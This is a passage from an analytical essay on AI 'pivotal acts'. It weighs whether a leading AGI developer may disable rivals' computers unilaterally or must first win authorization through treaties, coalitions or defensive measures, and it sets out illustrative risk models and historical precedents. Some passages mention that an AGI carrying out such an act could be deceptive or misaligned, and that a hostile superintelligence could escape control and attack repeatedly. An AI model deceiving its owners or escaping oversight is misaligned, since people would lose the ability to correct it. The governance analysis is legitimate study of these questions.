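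Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the electromagnetic-pulse emitters in Critch's example, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. This is a fair criticism of the example, because a worldwide network able to destroy computers coerces any state that doesn't want it, even if many other states helped build it. Sharing the work means more people consent, but it may not reduce the force needed against those who don't.

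Bensinger worried that adding steps and participants would make it harder to see whether a plan could work, and that promising projects would succumb to design by committee. He estimated a roughly 2 to 5 per cent chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process saves it. A commenter arguing with him gave about the same figure for planned pivotal acts, and thought the concept of a pivotal act steers people away from useful smaller measures, such as one with an 80 per cent chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Neither calculated his figure. They disagreed mainly about whether one large change or many small ones are more likely to save the world, and Critch's list of harms does little to settle that.

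### Costs without a comparison

Wentworth complained that Critch had not compared the two routes. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions that must come before it. He wrote that nobody can build a project able to carry out such an act without causing fear and panic in other laboratories along the way. Wentworth replied that his point still stood.

Critch's answer shows that a comparison has to include the harm from rivals' reactions to a plan, as well as the benefit of carrying it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with such a plan has a 10 per cent chance of ever being able to carry it out, and that the act would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points. On average the plan reduces the risk by 2.5 points. If fear and haste among rivals add 3 points whether or not the developer succeeds, the plan increases the risk overall,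 even though someone who considered only the final decision to act would see a gain of 25 points. If rivals' reactions add only 1 point, the plan reduces the risk by 1.5 points overall. Critch argued that this harm exists but didn't estimate its size, so we can't tell from his post which case we are in.

The same reasoning is weaker against a developer that never planned to act and unexpectedly finds that it can. Its rivals had no plan to fear, so most of the harm that comes from intending to act is absent. The act itself is still dangerous. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* mentions that invading other people's property on such a scale is risky in any case, and that the AGI doing it might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners do not understand. And if developers in general are known to favour acting whenever they can, rivals will treat that as an intention too.

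A different commenter thought Critch had misdiagnosed the people he was criticising. Nearly everyone who talks about pivotal acts, this commenter wrote, pictures a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no use if there is no way to make the United Nations care, and "humanity should do X" is not a plan. In the commenter's view, those who believe that institutions can be persuaded mostly reject unilateral acts already, for Critch's reasons. The others differ because they are much more pessimistic about persuading anyone, not because they are committing a fallacy.

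I̶t̶ seems the better diagnosis.

The argument that the danger justifies force is much harder to resist if nobody else will stop the other projects, so the dispute is about whether that premise is true. Critch doubts it because of the demonstration route, which the commenter acknowledged but did not find convincing. The commenter agreed with him that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm, and thought it worst when the advocates have little influence over the laboratories concerned, because such talk does damage without leading to anything.

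Another reader saw the choice as one of degree, arguing that a group could do without either technical or political ability only if it had unlimited amounts of the other, so any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this and said he had considered writing about the trade-off between doing the most good alone and preserving norms of consent.

The reader who objected to the word "legitimate" agreed it was very important that other people will notice, and get angry, if a private laboratory tries to stop them building AI. But to that reader, the word suggested a managerial class using it to attack whatever it disliked. Critch rewrote the sentence to refer instead to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors". His argument rests on how people react when someone coerces them, so it would be much weaker against an act that nobody feared beforehand or resisted afterwards.

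### Legitimacy as an absolute

Some people reject unauthorized power whatever its consequences. Amodei took this position in his post of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He applied the argument to government by AI, and added that he had also publicly and strongly opposed AI laboratories usurping power.

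He was answering Mills's (2026) Axios report, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Applying his principle to pivotal acts takes a further step, because "security" may mean protection from ordinary enemies or the survival of everyone alive. Someone could refuse to trade legitimacy for protection from ordinary enemies but hesitate when everyone's survival is at stake. Mills also quotes him as saying that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. In both the remark and the principle, he values who decides apart from how well they decide.

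Amodei had sounded more practical in February. In a podcast interview quoted by Obsolete, he suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document meant to guide the values of Anthropic's AI, but said he would not do it today "because the legislative process is so slow". The two statements do not strictly conflict, since declining to consult a legislature about a company document is very different from disabling a rival's computers. But he was putting off a more democratic procedure because it was slow, and a developer with a six-month lead would give the same reason.

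Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, does not think such input would meet his demand for public consent before anyone builds the technology. When Anthropic gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, it asked them how they would adjust Claude, not whether it should exist, and it remained free to ignore their answers. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without public consent.

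This criticism concerns risk as well as rights. If every developer had needed public permission before it started, there might be no emergency in which one of them had to choose between asking and acting. But the requirement would have had to bind all of them, because a single company that waited while the others kept building would have given up its lead and left the danger in place.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, asks for a ban that would bind everyone until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The first condition addresses risk, but the second would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that the danger had passed, so the statement treats consent as something people are owed in addition to safety. It does not say what a developer should do if the ban never comes and a reckless competitor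 is about to succeed.

Someone who holds the duty absolutely would ask first whatever the odds. In the earlier example, they would ask both when the danger from other developers was high and asking raised the total risk, and when that danger was low and asking lowered the total risk slightly. This position is consistent. Many people think a judge must not convict an innocent person to prevent a riot, and they don't have to believe the riot would be harmless. But because the duty applies at any level of risk, it can't be used to estimate that level.

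Bensinger rejected the absolute view. He wrote that a fire brigade is not a government, and that sometimes one should put out the fire and ask for everyone's opinion afterwards instead of holding a vote while the building burns. The comparison is a good argument against demanding a vote during an emergency, but a weaker defence of a developer acting on its own judgement, because a town usually sets up its fire brigade and authorizes it to break down doors before any fire starts.

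## Positions between the two

Several writers on AI risk have looked for options between acting alone and waiting for everyone's consent. Some would decide before an emergency who has permission to act, as a town does with its fire brigade, and some would accept permission from a few governments. Others doubt that anyone will need to take such drastic action.

### Permission given in advance

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch separates two ideas that he thinks people confuse. The first is that humanity should have tools for destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or a country building one recklessly. These tools might include non-nuclear electromagnetic-pulse devices that are quick to deploy over a wide area. The second idea is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build those tools. Critch accepts the first and rejects the second,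 although the device might be the same in both cases.

He likes A because a weapon aimed at hardware does less collateral damage than explosives or a brainwashing campaign, and he thinks this is the main reason well-meaning people arrive at both ideas. But his complaints about racing and fear apply to a competitor. A body that trains no AI of its own is not in the race, and it doesn't need an AGI, which might be deceptive, to carry out the order. Its tools are weaker, though, because a pulse device can disable a data centre but can't find hidden ones.

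Critch did not say who would give the order, or on what evidence. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, fills in both. It covers what they call Protective Actions, and the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Any state that has joined the treaty may act, against a member, a non-member or a private group. Companies get no such right.
2. The state needs credible evidence that the target is working to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. Its response must be necessary and proportionate.
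3. Force is a last resort. Outside emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the state first tries measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or disable or destroy hardware by military action. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a regime, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical.
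5. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it publishes a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
6. It stops when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, after a verified surrender or destruction of the target's chips, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed.
7. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order extra monitoring of the offender, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective action against it.

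In return, members promise not to treat a proper action as aggression and not to retaliate. This answers much of Critch's worry about backlash, because the states that might be targets have themselves given permission. But a state that never joined has made no such promise and would regard the same strike as an attack.

The review comes after a state has acted, so much depends on whether states wait for a ruling before acting. Any member can raise a concern, including about the misuse of protective actions. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that states will wait for the council's decision, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state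 from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The safeguards look weakest against the United States and China, the two strongest members. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own soil, because the council must approve inspections by consensus, and either would sit on the body that reviews its own strikes. Because any member may act on its own reading of the evidence, the most easily alarmed government could start a war that the others would have avoided.

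Even so, advance authorization can reduce the risk added by waiting. At the invented hazard rate of 10 per cent a month, three months of asking for permission added about 27 percentage points of risk. A one-week procedure would add about 2.4, and under the exception for emergencies a state could act immediately. Insisting on authorization then adds little risk during the crisis, because governments have already spent years negotiating the terms. If the crisis comes before they finish, or takes a form they did not foresee, insisting adds as much risk as it would have without those negotiations. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but a duty to regulate doesn't settle who may destroy whose computers.

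None of this would help our imaginary developer. Article XII gives a company no authority, and the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a scale some models had already passed by 2025. A developer with a system able to stop every rival would almost certainly have broken that limit, which would make it the target of enforcement.

Governments have delegated deadly authority in advance before. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time, or no means, to reach the president. The reasoning was similar, since a Soviet strike might kill him or cut the telephone lines before he could give an order. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the incoming national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on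 his own initiative if he could not get through. Delegation keeps the weapons usable if the president is killed, but a commander who cannot reach the president may be unable to tell whether he is dead or the line is broken.

This nearly went wrong on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, the B-59 was out of contact with Moscow while American ships dropped practice depth charges around it. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, until other officers talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details, and the captain may have had no formal authority to fire. But he had the torpedo, and he had to guess from the explosions and the lack of contact whether it was time to use it.

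Judging when to act could be harder with AI than with a nuclear attack, which is an observable event. Intelligence agencies would have to infer an imminent intention to build superintelligence from chips, electricity use and hiring, and they could be mistaken. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 also said they had credible evidence of forbidden weapons, and that evidence proved wrong. But a mistaken raid on a data centre would mostly destroy machines, as long as its owner didn't retaliate with something worse. Eisenhower's arrangement was also secret, and the Soviet Union had never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues want the permission written down publicly, because they expect clear terms to deter cheating and make abuse easier to recognise.

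### Permission from a few governments

A treaty that includes both the United States and China may take too long or never come. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would act with the consent of its member governments but not of the rest of the world. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority while sharing the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries decided it was better to stop competing. If that worked, the outcome would resemble that of a pivotal act, but would take years of pressure rather than one night.

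Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 and said more about safety. He wanted governments to be able to block a powerful model if independent tests showed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Coalition members would coordinate those rules, share chips, defend one another and admit any country that met their standards. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". That independence should make joining easier, but it also means nobody could order a joint shutdown. Our developer would have to get its own government's approval, then either wait for the allies or go ahead with that approval alone.

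By September he was considering agreements with countries that were not allies. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he pointed to the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for a speed limit on AI progress, though he did not know whether one was possible. He also thought a mandatory "kill switch" for risky AI, a proposal close to Critch's Idea A, could be a good idea. He had admitted that the joint governance by elected governments he favoured was years away.

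How much speed such a coalition would gain depends on who gives consent inside each country. Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". Executive branches can move much faster. His essay appeared on 11 June, and the next day the US Department of Commerce issued restrictions that required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Taken literally, "foreign users" includes people in the democracies that the coalition would need. An ally whose users lost access under such an order would have some reason to doubt that the coalition would keep making decisions jointly.

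Consent can also break down at home. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. Amodei said the company had accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the military wanted but refused two, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told CBS it had agreed to both limits in principle. Whoever was right, if a developer asked this government for permission to disable its rivals, the government might well respond by demanding the system. Even if a government consents, the public may not. In Obsolete, Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would vote to allow recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) in a citizens' assembly or referendum.

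The loss of trust is easier to see outside the coalition. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power, so their main task is not to squander it. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and both end up arming. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar complaint about the June plan.

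The physicist Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT works on AI safety, had attacked the 2024 version within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that an entente virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race because, although the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI that nobody can control. Tegmark thought people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling the kind of system he expected first, a language model combined with memory, databases and other tools.

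His conclusion depends heavily on the chance that the first AGI escapes control. If that chance is 90 per cent whoever builds it, who wins matters only one time in ten. If it is 10 per cent, somebody who expects a rival's victory to mean permanent dictatorship could still think a race worth the danger, even if racing raised the chance to 30 per cent. One commenter on Tegmark's post thought this was the real disagreement, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody intervened, well above his estimate of doom from AI. If the guess is right, it would explain why two people who both fear losing control recommend opposite policies.

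Tegmark's own plan begins with each country setting safety standards out of self-interest. Companies could sell any "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps with specific goals. AGI would have to wait, like an unapproved drug, until its makers could give numerical guarantees of safety. He cites the standards for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Once the United States and China had adopted such standards, Tegmark expects they would have an incentive to collaborate on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following suit. Like Amodei, he would let a few governments decide for everyone, but his plan looks better on the risk of retaliation because it includes China, the state best able to retaliate.

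Supporters of a coalition think that how much risk authorization adds depends on whose consent is required. They think developers can safely wait for their own elected governments, at least if those governments have set up the necessary procedures beforehand. Waiting for the whole world, they believe, would let authoritarian states block measures that protect everyone.

### Doing without a decisive act

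Tool AI resembles an older proposal by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could consist of many services that together do everything people want from a superintelligence, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a drug, another might check the design, and others might develop new services.

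If AI developed that way, no laboratory would suddenly gain the power to stop all the others, so the developer's dilemma might never arise. Drexler argued that even if somebody built a dangerous agent, a well-prepared world already using highly capable services for its security need not be vulnerable.

But companies have not kept to bounded services. Scher and colleagues point out that AI systems are getting better at long tasks and at pursuing goals, as in software engineering. This doesn't refute Drexler, because people can still break work into limited pieces, but it suggests customers won't do so unless they have a reason to.

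Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued more broadly in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that protect against attack more than those that help attackers. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for defensive. His examples included cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. If such defences brought the danger from everyone else below about 26 per cent, the threshold in the earlier example, it would be safer for the careful developer to ask first and wait for an answer.

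Many of these defences also need no mandate, since a school can install air filters and a bank can fix its software without coercing anybody. But some of the most important ones need regulatory approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that without reform AI will overload the system. He thinks faster approval could help defend against biological attacks. Requiring authorization in this case delays the defenders but not a terrorist with a new virus.

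The main objection is that defences cannot keep up with some attacks. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology where attacks need few resources and protection is infeasibly hard. Even defences that would eventually work may come too late. People might one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also lead to entirely new weapons, and Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Amodei partly agrees, and expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyberattacks because attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

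The gaps left by voluntary adoption matter more for some threats than for others. Air filters in half of a city's buildings would still slow an epidemic, but a thief needs only one badly guarded copy to steal a dangerous model.

A commenter on Critch's April 2022 post wanted the leading project to protect people rather than shut down its rivals. The commenter also argued that deterrence can work even where attack is easier than defence. With nuclear weapons, for example, no country could reliably stop a large missile attack, but each could retaliate. The commenter thought that threatening to shut down an AI if it attacked arguably violated norms much less than shutting it down beforehand. A project that was already ahead would also be hard to beat unless attack was very much easier than defence.

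Threatening punishment is a reasonable way to deter a government or company that wants to survive. It is weaker against a terrorist who expects to die, or a developer that releases a dangerous system by accident, because neither is weighing the punishment. It also assumes that the first general AI is safe. And somebody has to carry out the threat, which again raises the question of who authorized them.

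Resilience measures such as stockpiles, spare power systems and offline backups can keep an attack from becoming a global catastrophe, whatever the attacker wants. They work best against a single attack. A hostile superintelligence could watch people recover and attack again, so the case for resilience is stronger against misuse by people than against an AI that has escaped control.

In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that the world might need the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, and would stop running without them. This is advance authorization built into hardware, but unlike with Article XII, no single government could trigger it by raiding a neighbour.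 However, the mechanism would have to be in place before the emergency, and chips already in use would lack it.

The delays below are rough judgements, not forecasts.

| Position | Who authorizes | Expected delay | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorization | Treaty members, before the emergency | Years to negotiate, then days or none | The emergency comes first, or a state acts on false evidence |
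| Permission from a few | The governments of a coalition | Years to build, though one executive can act in days | States outside the coalition race or retaliate |
| Voluntary defence | Each adopter, with regulators for some products | None to begin, years to cover most people | An attack outruns the defences |

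## How much time there would be and how long authorization takes

Authorization that takes years to negotiate is no use to a developer with a six-month lead. A shorter procedure might help, but whether the developer should go through it depends on how dangerous the wait is and how likely authorization is to be granted. The model below, invented for this report as an illustration, combines these two factors.

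### A model of waiting

Say that the developer asks for permission and gets an answer after *T* months. The hazard rate in the meantime is *h* per month, so the world gets through the wait with probability e^(−*hT*). The authorities grant permission with probability *q* (a letter that stood for something else in the earlier table). If they grant it, the developer acts and a residual risk *a* remains. If they refuse, the developer obeys and a larger risk *n* remains. Insisting on authorization then leaves a total risk of

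1 − e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *qa* − (1 − *q*)*n*)

and it makes catastrophe more likely only if this exceeds *u*, the residual risk of acting at once. With a six-month wait, *a* at 10 per cent and *n* at 40 per cent, the results are:

| Hazard rate per month (*h*) | Chance of permission (*q*) | Total risk of insisting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 44.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 18.1% |

These inputs are all invented. In the earlier example, acting at once left a total risk of 34 per cent if everyone else was very dangerous and 23 per cent if they were less so. If *u* is 34 per cent and permission has a 50 per cent chance of being granted, insisting on it is safer as long as the hazard rate stays below about 2.1 per cent a month. If *u* is 23 per cent and the chance of permission is the same, insisting is riskier than acting at once, even at a hazard rate of zero.

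Separating the risk added by waiting from the risk added by possible refusal explains that last result. Certain and immediate permission would leave a risk of 10 per cent. An even chance of refusal raises this to 25 per cent even with no delay, and waiting six months at the lower hazard rate adds only another 4.4 points. People who object to asking usually talk about delay, but with these numbers possible refusal adds more risk. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, the six-month wait adds 19 points, more than the 15 from possible refusal. If the answer came within a week, the total risk would be only about 26 per cent even at that higher rate.

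A developer that asks, hears "no" and acts anyway is not insisting on authorization. It would still benefit from having outsiders check its plan, but it would have warned everyone who wanted to stop it.

Holding the hazard rate constant is a large simplification. In our imaginary case, the rate is probably low while only one developer has the system and rises sharply when its rivals catch up. Waiting for an answer may therefore add little risk if it comes a week before the lead runs out, but an answer two weeks later may be useless. The next three sections cover what changes *u* and *h*: how well the developer judges, how rivals respond to its intentions, and whether the result of its act would last.

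### How long a lead lasts

No developer has the kind of system this argument is about, so the evidence on leads comes from today's models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap is not closing on this measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026 for cybersecurity, the capability that matters most for a plan to disable other people's computers.

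These figures are a rough guide to the developer's lead. Its nearest competitor is probably another closed laboratory, which may be only weeks behind, and someone who stole a copy of the model would not be behind at all. On the other hand, public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, since the gap on private benchmarks has been nearly twice as long. Companies also do not release their best models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An index of public models would not have shown how far ahead those models were.

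A short lead leaves less time to seek authorization, because if the procedure outlasts the lead, rivals will have systems as good as the developer's. But a short lead also gives the developer a smaller advantage to act on. Epoch's four-month gap was about the size of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the owner of GPT-5.5 probably could not have disabled everyone who had a model like GPT-5. Rivals only slightly behind can defend their networks, repair the damage and hit back, all of which raises *u*. A long lead makes success more likely, but it also gives the developer time to seek authorization.

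The case for acting without permission is therefore strongest when a developer gains a very large advantage in very few months. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research, and there is now some evidence that it does.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

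METR's findings have some serious weaknesses as public evidence. Anthropic could redact them, and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Epoch AI had also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may be slower. METR also acknowledged that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but added, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

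Other estimates from 2026 are not directly comparable. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model that spring, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output if a line of code was worth as much as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if researchers work twice as fast, the whole company's pace may not double, because experiments still need computers and time. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR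 (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

Even with a reliable estimate of acceleration, we could not predict how leads would change without knowing which developers speed up. If one developer works at twice its rival's speed for a year, it adds a year to its lead, measured at the rival's pace, unless the rival copies or steals its methods. If both double their speed, an existing six-month lead shrinks to three months while the difference in ability stays the same. A company that accelerates alone therefore gains time to seek authorization as well as power to act, while shared acceleration reduces its time without changing its advantage in ability. Yudkowsky's argument for acting quickly depends on something like shared acceleration, starting from a much larger gap in ability than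 Epoch has measured.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that other developers don't know some of what is behind its speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that revealing what drives it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer that asks for permission would have to reveal much the same information. METR's visit shows that a company can show a lot of this information to a small group of outsiders without publishing it, but everyone else then has to trust the group's judgement.

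The visit also showed that a company may not know, or may not tell, when its pace is changing. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and planned to have stronger protections against theft by the time it reached it. In August the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR later judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. Officials who rely on a company's account may therefore start deliberating late, and the months they lose beforehand also count towards *T*.

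### How fast authorities have moved

Governments and international bodies have sometimes authorized drastic action within days. Each case below covers the time from a triggering event to the decision that allowed action.

| Decision | Trigger | Permission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN military help for South Korea | Invasion, 25 June 1950 | Security Council, 27 June 1950 | 2 days |
| US authorization of force | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Signed into law, 18 September 2001 | 7 days |
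| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in the US | Application, 20 November 2020 | Drug regulator, 11 December 2020 | 3 weeks |
| Force to free Kuwait | Invasion, 2 August 1990 | UN Resolution 678, 29 November 1990 | 17 weeks |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Signed, September 1987 | 28 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Founded, July 1957 | 12 years |

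In 2001 Congress passed the resolution in three days, and President Bush signed it four days later. The Security Council was even quicker in 1950, partly because the Soviet Union was boycotting it and so cast no veto. In 1990 the Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the first day and imposed sanctions on the fifth. Much of the delay after that was deliberate, since the Council's members wanted to see whether sanctions would work and the United States was still moving troops to the Gulf. Resolution 678, which authorized force seventeen weeks after the invasion, then gave Iraq until 15 January to leave. Those seventeen weeks are therefore a poor measure of how fast the Council could have decided if it had thought every week was dangerous.

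All the quick decisions came from existing bodies that already had the power to decide. The slowest decisions required new rules or a new institution. This supports authorizing action in advance, so that the slow work is done before an emergency. It also suggests that founding a treaty body during an emergency would be slow.

The authorities that approved those wars were also asked for permission after the enemy had attacked, an advantage the developer's government would lack. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He cites the Montreal Protocol as a case where swift action was possible, though even that took more than two years. He warns that governments find it hard to act on climate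 change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and that AI moves faster with no consensus at all. If only an attack or an accident produces quick permission, the developer needs a disaster bad enough to persuade officials but small enough for them to survive.

Fast authorization also has a drawback, because permission granted within a week may involve little of the checking that would make *a* lower than *u*. The 2001 resolution was broad, and later presidents used it to justify force against groups that did not exist when Congress voted.

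### The Seattle Flu Study

Those who think waiting is dangerous can point to a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues ran the Seattle Flu Study, which collected nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms across the Seattle region. On 21 January 2020 officials announced the country's first confirmed case of the new coronavirus, in a man who lived just north of the city. The team had a stock of local swabs and could test them.

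Federal and state officials would not let the flu study's researchers test for the coronavirus. Participants had agreed to flu research, but not to coronavirus tests whose results might go to health authorities. The study's research laboratories also lacked the certification needed to report results to patients. And because a public health emergency had been declared, new tests now needed emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration. Meanwhile, the government's own test kits were faulty and its rules largely confined testing to travellers and their contacts, so hardly anyone could have detected local spread.

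On 25 February, five weeks after the first case, the team began testing swabs without approval. Within days it found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. The researchers decided they had to tell the local health department. The teenager, who had felt well enough to go back to school, went home. Trevor Bedford, a biologist on the project, compared the virus's genome with that of the January case and inferred that the virus had been spreading undetected for about six weeks.

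Officials first told the team to stop, then allowed it to test future swabs if participants signed a new consent form, but not the thousands already in storage. In early March, state regulators told the team to stop until its laboratory had clinical certification. In May, the Food and Drug Administration made a successor project, which sent home test kits to Seattle residents, pause for several weeks.

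This is a clear case of rules made for ordinary times delaying people who turned out to be right. It may be what Critch's reader had in mind when he complained about calling a COVID test illegitimate. But the delay probably did less harm than it seemed to at the time. Later genetic studies suggested that a different traveller started the Seattle outbreak in late January or February, so the earliest tests would probably have found nothing. The five-week delay may have lost the city a few weeks' warning at most, though that is still a lot in an epidemic that doubles every few days.

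In the model's terms, the hazard rate was high and *u* was close to zero. Testing a swab already in the freezer could do little worse than breach somebody's privacy or give a false result. The team also promptly reported its findings to officials who could make it stop, and who did. The developer's act, by contrast, is dangerous in itself, and nobody could stop it the next day. The Seattle case is good evidence that regulators can be too slow in an emergency, but it can't show that a drastic act is safe, because the researchers did nothing drastic.

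### Gain-of-function research as a test

Critch thought humanity, not AI companies, should develop emergency tools for destroying AI hardware. In the comments on Critch's April 2022 post, Yudkowsky called this obviously impossible in real life. He said he would doff his hat "in amazement" and change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch could bring it about. He suggested that Critch first get gain-of-function research banned, which he thought should be vastly simpler.

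Wentworth thought regulating research that makes viruses more dangerous was a simpler problem than regulating AI. Everyone knows what a plague looks like and why it is frightening, he argued, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice. He added that no enormous industry depended on the virus research, and that the world already had ideas for regulating it and demonstrations of how alarming it could be. Another commenter had heard people talk vaguely about campaigning for a ban on the research as practice for AI. This commenter recalled that biosecurity experts preferred easier ways to reduce the risk from pathogens, but they may not have considered the ban's value as practice.

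The record before 2022 supports Wentworth's pessimism about demonstrations. In 2011 two research groups reported making versions of bird flu that passed between ferrets through the air. The scientists voluntarily paused the work for a year. The US government did not pause funding for such research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases until October 2014, after a summer of accidents in federal laboratories involving anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. It ended the pause in December 2017.

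The United States has since gone further. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such federally funded work at home until the government had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, and the government missed that deadline. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research but did not ban that research.

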